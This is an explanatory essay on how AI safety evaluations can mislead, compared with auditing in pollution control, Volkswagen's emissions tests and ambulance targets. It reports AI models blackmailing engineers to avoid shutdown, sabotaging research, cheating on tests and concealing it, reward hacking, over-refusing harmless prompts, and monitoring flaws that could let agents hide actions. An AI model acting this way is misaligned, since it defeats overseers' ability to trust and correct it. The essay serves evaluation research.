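The prompts can also leave out a whole way of using the model. Nearly all the harmlessness training tasks for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats in which the model had no tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat. But when Claude 4 acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A refusal rate from ordinary chats would have given little warning of this.

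The crudest way to score a refusal is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) gives the formula:

refusal rate = responses containing refusal keywords / number of prompts

Fixed rules for detecting refusals count an answer as a refusal if it starts with an apology, even when it then helps. They also miss soft refusals, partial help and help that follows a safety warning, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two AI judges instead. Even a good judge may have trouble classifying a response in which the model refuses a request and then does something similar to what was asked, as GPT-5.5 did in SecureBio's protein-design task.

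A model that refuses every request scores 100% on a safety test that counts only refusals. Evaluators can detect this excessive refusal with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which include harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) concludes that the refusal rate alone can't represent both safety and helpfulness. If evaluators measure the two separately, someone still has to decide how many harmless questions, such as those from nurses, a model may refuse for each dangerous request it blocks.

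Thresholds add false precision. If a model refuses 95 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so the developer can't be sure that the model meets a 90% threshold even on prompts of the same kind. Averages can also hide a poor result on one test. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into one number that people commonly read as the model's safety. A model that averages 90% may have scored 90% on all five tests, or 100% on four and 50% on the fifth.

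### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. For 26 chat models, they combined each model's scores on 12 capability tests into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.

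Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test. The correlation is 100% if both put the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated. The capability tests averaged 67.5%, so a safety test with a similar figure adds little information about how models differ. They called anything below 40% low.

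| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31% |
| Avoiding flattery of the user's views | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

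The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests largely rose with models' general capability. A developer could therefore raise its score on those tests by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing", whether the developer is honestly confused or deliberately misleading.

The choice of formula can cause the problem, as one of their examples shows. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always gives 100% as its confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and gives 60%. The first has a Brier score of 0.10 and the second has 0.24, so the overconfident model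 scores much better than the perfectly calibrated one. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Models that know more probably do repeat fewer falsehoods, which is good for their users. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that don't shrink anyway as models improve. A low correlation isn't evidence that a test is good, either. WMDP's correlation with capability is negative almost by definition, because the researchers scored ignorance of dangerous subjects as safety.

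The figure of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety test. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Few people would take a high GPQA score as evidence that a model is safe. The sample was also only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true correlation from about −10% to 60%, whereas a measured 82% implies a true correlation of at least about 60%. The high correlations are therefore much firmer evidence than the low ones.

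### What later studies found

BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. The ambiguous ones don't contain enough information to answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. The others supply the missing facts, which makes them closer to a reading test, and are meant mainly for comparison. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the second kind had a 77% correlation with capability, and criticised Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety measure.

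Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Accuracy on BBQ still correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, and it was often the only bias result that developers reported in recent commercial releases. This supports the earlier warning with a larger set of models.

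Desai and colleagues also grouped 39 safety benchmarks under seven concepts and found that benchmarks within a group often ranked the models quite differently. This suggests that tests with the same name can measure different things, a separate problem from the one Ren and colleagues had shown, in which one property is measured under several names. Some of the differences may be legitimate, since "bias" covers many kinds of behaviour. But a developer that has several tests of "bias" to choose from can pick the one on which its model does best.

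Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model finds. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

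F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. Yet all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree, which the program can't do. A developer could benefit from this without cheating, since training that makes a model more likely to label any record unsafe could raise its score.

Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't take refusals into account, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that declines. Of the 18 models tested on all three main tests, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, but in R-Judge it labelled 96% of the harmless records as unsafe. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was bad at the tasks. If so, a more capable model that was equally willing to help would do worse.

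The link with capability also depends on which part of the result a researcher uses. In R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. Wang and colleagues also report an early mistake. With seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly on safe R-Judge records, but with 18 models the correlation was almost zero.

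Safety tests sometimes agree. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test, after allowing for general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so AgentHarm probably captures something real about that behaviour. A model that does well on both could still be unsafe in other ways.

### Training on the test

Developers can also train a model on situations that resemble a safety test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it was hard to tell whether companies' training had simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. She linked to a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued that April in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026) that leading models oversell their progress,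 play down problems and sometimes cheat. He thought this was most visible in long, difficult work that is hard to check, which is also the hardest kind to turn into a benchmark.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the concern at Anthropic. They wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the company's own tests, in which the model has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined that chance. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

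Training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that the researchers had kept out of training. They called such training risky because it made bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Another data set consisted of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, so it looked quite unlike the tests. With a tenth as much text as the first experiment, it reduced misbehaviour on the tests to about the same level as the best test-like data, and the model also did better in the audit.

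Anthropic had trained two models that it sold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. The models may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the cause than the experiments are.

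Small changes to a scenario can also affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An evaluator who always used the model's real name would have underestimated its tendency to sabotage.

Training a model on scenarios similar to those in a test can raise its score while making the score much less informative. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test 95% of the time and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time. If an evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the model is well behaved from 50% to 83%. If training on similar scenarios raises the pass rates to 99% and 90%, a pass raises that probability only to 52%.

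Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes precautions against overfitting to its alignment tests. The company wrote that it had built no copies or near-copies of those tests for training. When an audit finds a problem, the company writes a simple new test for that problem, uses different data to fix it, and keeps the audit itself out of training. It rated the remaining risk as low.

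This is a sensible design, and it answers the main objection to the earlier training. But the separation is incomplete, because the audits still determine which problems the staff fix. The report acknowledges that frequent adjustments in response to test results can cause overfitting even if no test question enters the training data. Without access to that data, an outsider also can't confirm that it contained no near-copies of test questions.

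Developers can also break their own careful rules by mistake. A technical fault gave the programs that scored Mythos Preview during training access to its chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes in one stage. Anthropic had meant to keep that text out of scoring. The fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, smaller fault in Opus 4.6 and argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding it. Anthropic disclosed these mistakes, but they could make a model's reasoning look cleaner just as deliberate training would.

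AI may soon do much of this work. Anthropic researchers studying automated alignment research chose to start with known alignment failures, partly because public benchmarks such as HarmBench provide a proxy for success. They treat checking whether a fix works elsewhere as part of the task. That check will become more important, because an AI system that can try thousands of fixes is more likely to find one that improves only the score.

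### When the model cheats

A model can game a test without its developer's help. On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated more than any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

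The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Neither method is right, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, but might have managed it honestly. The range is so wide partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so a few attempts can change the result a lot. METR considered none of the figures reliable, but still thought the model was not far beyond its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

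OpenAI's own monitoring caught the cheating, and METR praised the company for sharing what it had found. A developer trying to game the evaluation to impress customers could have kept quiet and hoped for the highest figure.

METR found such obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because more serious problems would probably show up as well. It said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they "may have learned to evade detection". A falling rate of cheating is therefore hard to interpret without evidence about how the developer reduced it.

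In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, though no one at OpenAI had asked them to. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

A developer could produce this kind of behaviour by accident if it failed to notice ordinary flaws in its training tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both models learned to cheat and kept cheating on new tasks with a different structure.

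Developers look for such faults but miss some. Anthropic reported that its training monitor caught about 90% of the sample cheats used to test it. The misses included cases in which a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher who teaches only what the test covers. Such cases are also hard to call cheating, since the model may have done the graded part well.

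Even when a model passes a test honestly, the result may be a poor guide to how it performs in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons overstate what AI can do because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google which suggest that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. These figures are internal, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

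### Thresholds and promises

Developers use measurements like these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policies. The answer can depend on definitions as much as on the evidence. If the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic is just below it, but the upper end of the confidence interval is well above it. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all progress or only AI's contribution. Given METR's rough estimate of AI's share, a company could truthfully report that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI alone had not yet doubled it.

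A finding of "not crossed" could also be correct when a company makes it but wrong by the time outsiders have checked it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only about six weeks before METR reported a rough doubling.

A developer can avoid some of this trouble by stating in advance which quantity it will use, how it will treat uncertainty and when it will measure again. Few do so in enough detail. Cotra wrote that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, outsiders can't show that a developer has broken a promise to keep risk low.

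Companies can also change what happens when they cross a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Publicly changing a promise differs from manipulating a measurement. The change may make a company measure more honestly, because a company that has to stop work when it crosses a risk threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. But it also makes an honest result less useful. Anthropic could now report that its safeguards were inadequate and continue anyway because a competitor was close behind.

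### Evidence of intent

Correlations like those in *Safetywashing* can show that a measure is weak, but not why a company reported it. Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability work is labelled as safety work: famous safety researchers did it, the company wants good publicity, or someone is applying for a grant. All three are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how common each one is. Google DeepMind's use of the BBQ reading questions could easily have been careless.

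Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios was deliberate, which makes it stronger evidence. But Kutasov and colleagues describe it as an obvious first attempt to fix bad behaviour, and Anthropic itself published the finding that it hadn't worked. To show an intent to mislead, an investigator would need evidence that staff knew that the score no longer reflected the model's general behaviour and presented it as if it did. The "factor of 2" wording in Anthropic's August risk report comes closer to such evidence, because the private version contained a fuller statement, though caution could also explain the difference.

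Developers have also acted against their immediate interests. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Since the tests were OpenAI's own, a company that cared only about measures outsiders could see would have had little reason to shelve the release.

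OpenAI may also have been protecting itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could have hurt the company more than a delay would. The decision to delay therefore shows that OpenAI took its test results seriously, but not which motive was stronger. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a bad internal result if it delays a product that customers are expecting. If a developer gets a similar result and releases the model anyway, outsiders may never learn that the test took place.

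## How firms in older industries responded to outside tests

In some older industries, investigators later checked firms' reports against their own measurements, which showed how wrong the reports were and sometimes why. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)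 for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test different audit terms in a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new terms for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the others kept hiring their own auditors.

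Under the new terms, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

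Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at plants audited on the usual terms, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check. The first two rows of the table cover airborne particles from boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" means 75–100% of the legal maximum.

| | Usual terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
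| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' overstatement of compliance, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

On the usual terms, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit. The colleges found that 59% did.

Honest measurement error would have scattered readings on both sides of the limit instead of piling them up just below it. If the plants had been complying as cheaply as possible, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a safe number without measuring anything, even at plants that were cleaner than the number suggested. This avoided work as much as it favoured the client, and the usual terms rewarded both.

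Some audit firms worked on both sets of terms at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants on the new terms than at plants on the old ones. The firms could evidently report high readings when they had a reason to, so incompetence doesn't explain the false reports either.

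Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so part of the gap between their readings and the colleges' may exist because plants switched on their pollution controls for the day. But plants on the new terms also knew when the auditor was coming, and had more reason to prepare, so advance notice can't explain why their auditors reported more pollution.

More truthful reports also seem to have led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that averaged 191. The legal limit was 30, so such a plant would still be far over it, which fits the finding that the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator often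 only wrote a letter to a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reports. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The effect was clear for water but not for air.

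Duflo and colleagues introduced the new terms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the plants on the new terms jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also point out that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and checks do less good if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency. Two years may also have been too short for the colleges' staff to start colluding with auditors.

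Under both sets of terms, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year. Some results suggest that under the usual terms, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones, as disclosure theory predicts.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A firm that complies only during tests has to know when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers gave their diesel cars software that could recognise an official emissions test. In the United States, certification testing takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust.

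The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could emit little nitrogen oxide. Because American limits were strict, it paid West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States. The engineers who exposed the problem were not looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project, put the award at about $69,000.

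For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third was at or below the limit except on hilly roads, where it exceeded the limit about tenfold.

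The two dirtiest cars then passed the official test in a Californian state laboratory. The first emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit, so its road emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times as high. Engines normally pollute more when they start cold, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so this difference should have lowered the road figures. None of the cars showed a fault code.

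These measurements established the gap but not its cause. Even the third car, which mostly complied, had done badly on hills, and earlier tests in Europe had also found high emissions on the road. A manufacturer can produce such a gap by designing the engine mainly for laboratory conditions, without any software that recognises a test. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

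A timeline by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), lists a voluntary recall by Volkswagen in December 2014, seven months after the report. The proof of intent came on 3 September 2015, when Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's air regulator that the company had used a "defeat device". Later that month, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens. Regulators could not have found the problem by repeating their standard laboratory test, because the cars passed it.

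### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 the target counted heavily in the government's published star ratings. A service that missed it badly got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job.

Health inspectors found that staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows that some services recorded a spike in calls at eight minutes and a shortage just after it. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. The inspectors used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and looked for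 services that had recorded fewer than predicted.

A spike in recorded response times can also have an innocent cause. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) includes a service with a spike at every whole minute. Its staff had rounded many response times when entering them by hand, so the spikes came from bad record-keeping rather than an attempt to meet the target.

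The target also produced real improvements. Three of 32 English services met it in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland had the same target without the star ratings, and their services were still reaching fewer than 60% of such calls in time. The inspectors estimated that altering times had improved a service's result by at most 6%, while some results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Altered times therefore did not account for most of the gain at those services.

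But the 6% covers only one kind of manipulation. Each service decided for itself what counted as category A, and the proportion of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Services also started the clock at different moments. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but the inspectors found hard evidence only once. Bevan and Hamblin thought the differences in definition were more troubling than the spikes, and nobody knows how much they contributed.

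Even an accurate response time is only a proxy for saving lives. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests found that 6% of patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that this would rise to 8–10% if ambulances arrived within five to eight minutes. The star ratings did not measure survival. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, which would help more patients in total but leave rural ones waiting longer. Performance on less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, hardly improved. Under the old rules, the clock stopped even if the first to arrive was a paramedic on a motorbike. The NHS later replaced the target with a seven-minute one that depended on when the right vehicle arrived, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*.

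Neglecting unmeasured work did more harm in an eye clinic. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report on a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This is a clear example of the multitask problem, since the hospital did not need to falsify any figures to meet its target while neglecting other patients.

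The government had no systematic way to check figures that hospitals and ambulance services supplied about themselves. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole". In 2004–05, for example, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember, though probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

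The practice continued after inspectors exposed it. Auditors later found that control-room staff at the Wiltshire ambulance service had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors identified the service as one of the worst offenders. A national audit in 2006, which began after whistle-blowers at one service contacted the NHS fraud office, found inaccurate times at six of the 31 services.

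### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

A company or bank that issues debt usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The issuer can choose the agency, as a Gujarati factory can choose its auditor. Later defaults and downgrades give some evidence of whether the rating was right.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of whether this arrangement biases ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang examined an agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team that dealt with business did, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had better information than its published ratings reflected.

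Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This comes closer to testing the effect of payment itself, but it is still a correlation, because companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate. Neither study assigned payment at random, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

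Reforms have mostly left the basic arrangement unchanged. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it liked, but the issuer could still choose a different agency next time. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

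### How far the comparison with AI goes

Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because they could test ordinary cars on public roads without the company's help. An evaluator can similarly test a released AI model by putting new, realistic questions to the public service. If the developer uses a model only internally, the evaluator has to ask for access, and the developer then knows when the test will happen.

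The spike at eight minutes was visible because each service recorded many calls against one fixed limit. An AI developer releases only a few leading models a year and often changes its tests between them. If it stopped testing whenever a result fell just below a danger threshold, outsiders would have too few comparable results to see a cluster.

The greatest difference is that pollution has an agreed physical measure and catastrophic risk from AI does not. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure its emissions again, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Even a decade without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone tell a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one, because the chance of such a decade would be about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second.

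This affects some of the Gujarat remedies more than others. Random assignment and central payment would remove an AI evaluator's reason to please the developer, even if no one could measure the true risk. Paying for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with the evaluator's. If a central fund paid evaluators for matching a second evaluator's estimate of catastrophic risk, both could do well by giving the conventional answer, and an evaluator who had noticed something new would lose money by reporting it.

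A second person can check some parts of a safety case, such as whether a filter ran on a particular day's traffic, how often a model refused a fixed set of prompts, and whether a survey table matches the original replies. METR found Anthropic's miscounted survey answer with this kind of check. Unannounced checks on a random sample of such facts would probably deter false statements about them, but would do much less to correct a biased judgement about what the facts imply.

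Random assignment would also be harder to run for AI. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they took standard measurements. Many AI evaluators are specialists, so a simple lottery might send a biology group to assess hacking. A central body could draw lots within each speciality. It could also make assignments last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books.

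Gujarat's regulator could also act on what the auditors told it. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. The dirtiest plants probably cut their pollution because an accurate report could now lead to a penalty like that. If nobody can impose a comparable penalty on an AI developer, better terms for evaluators may produce more truthful reports without making the models safer.

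## Closer access and legal duties

AI evaluators have rarely had as much access as Gujarat's pollution auditors, or the backing of a regulator with comparable powers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the company, while laws in Europe and the United States made some disclosures compulsory. These changes could expose misleading claims that no test of a finished model would reveal. They could also give developers another target to optimise for, because a company can learn to pass audits much as it can learn to do well on benchmarks.

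### What an evaluator can check from inside

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators start with three areas central to managing the risks of internal use: how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. An evaluator inside the company can read the monitoring code, try to evade the monitoring, and check whether the logs match the developer's description.

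METR and Redwood Research did some of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

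Nobody could have found these faults by questioning a model, and OpenAI gained more from the exercise than a good score. It told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers can be fairly confident that the faults existed, since OpenAI acknowledged the findings, but they have only OpenAI's word that the repairs work. The evaluators could settle that with little effort by returning to try the same exploits.

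### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on 15 October. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
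| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. When Anthropic named Faculty as an embedded evaluator in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

The six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

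Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from METR. There are good reasons for all three exclusions, but each leaves METR relying on Anthropic. Without customer data, METR can't see for itself how people misuse Claude. Privilege protects legal advice, but a company could abuse it by routing awkward safety discussions through its lawyers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but Anthropic decides when they do. A new design could matter a great deal for safety if, for example, it let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

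Anthropic can redact only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, which improves on the terms for METR's autumn study of the pace of research. But even a narrow category can contain most of the relevant facts. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and evaluators need such details to judge how fast a company is improving its models. If METR objects publicly to a redaction, readers at least learn that someone who has seen the passage thinks they should see it too.

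### METR's proposal and OpenAI's terms

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower than both METR's proposal and Altman's promise, judging by the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

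| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
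| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intended a longer follow-up in early 2027.

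Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

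This falls well short of METR's request for private interviews. An employee with a complaint about their manager has little reason to approach an evaluator who must then tell the company. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support his complaint about access. It will be clearer from the terms OpenAI offers in 2027 whether it is retreating or starting small.

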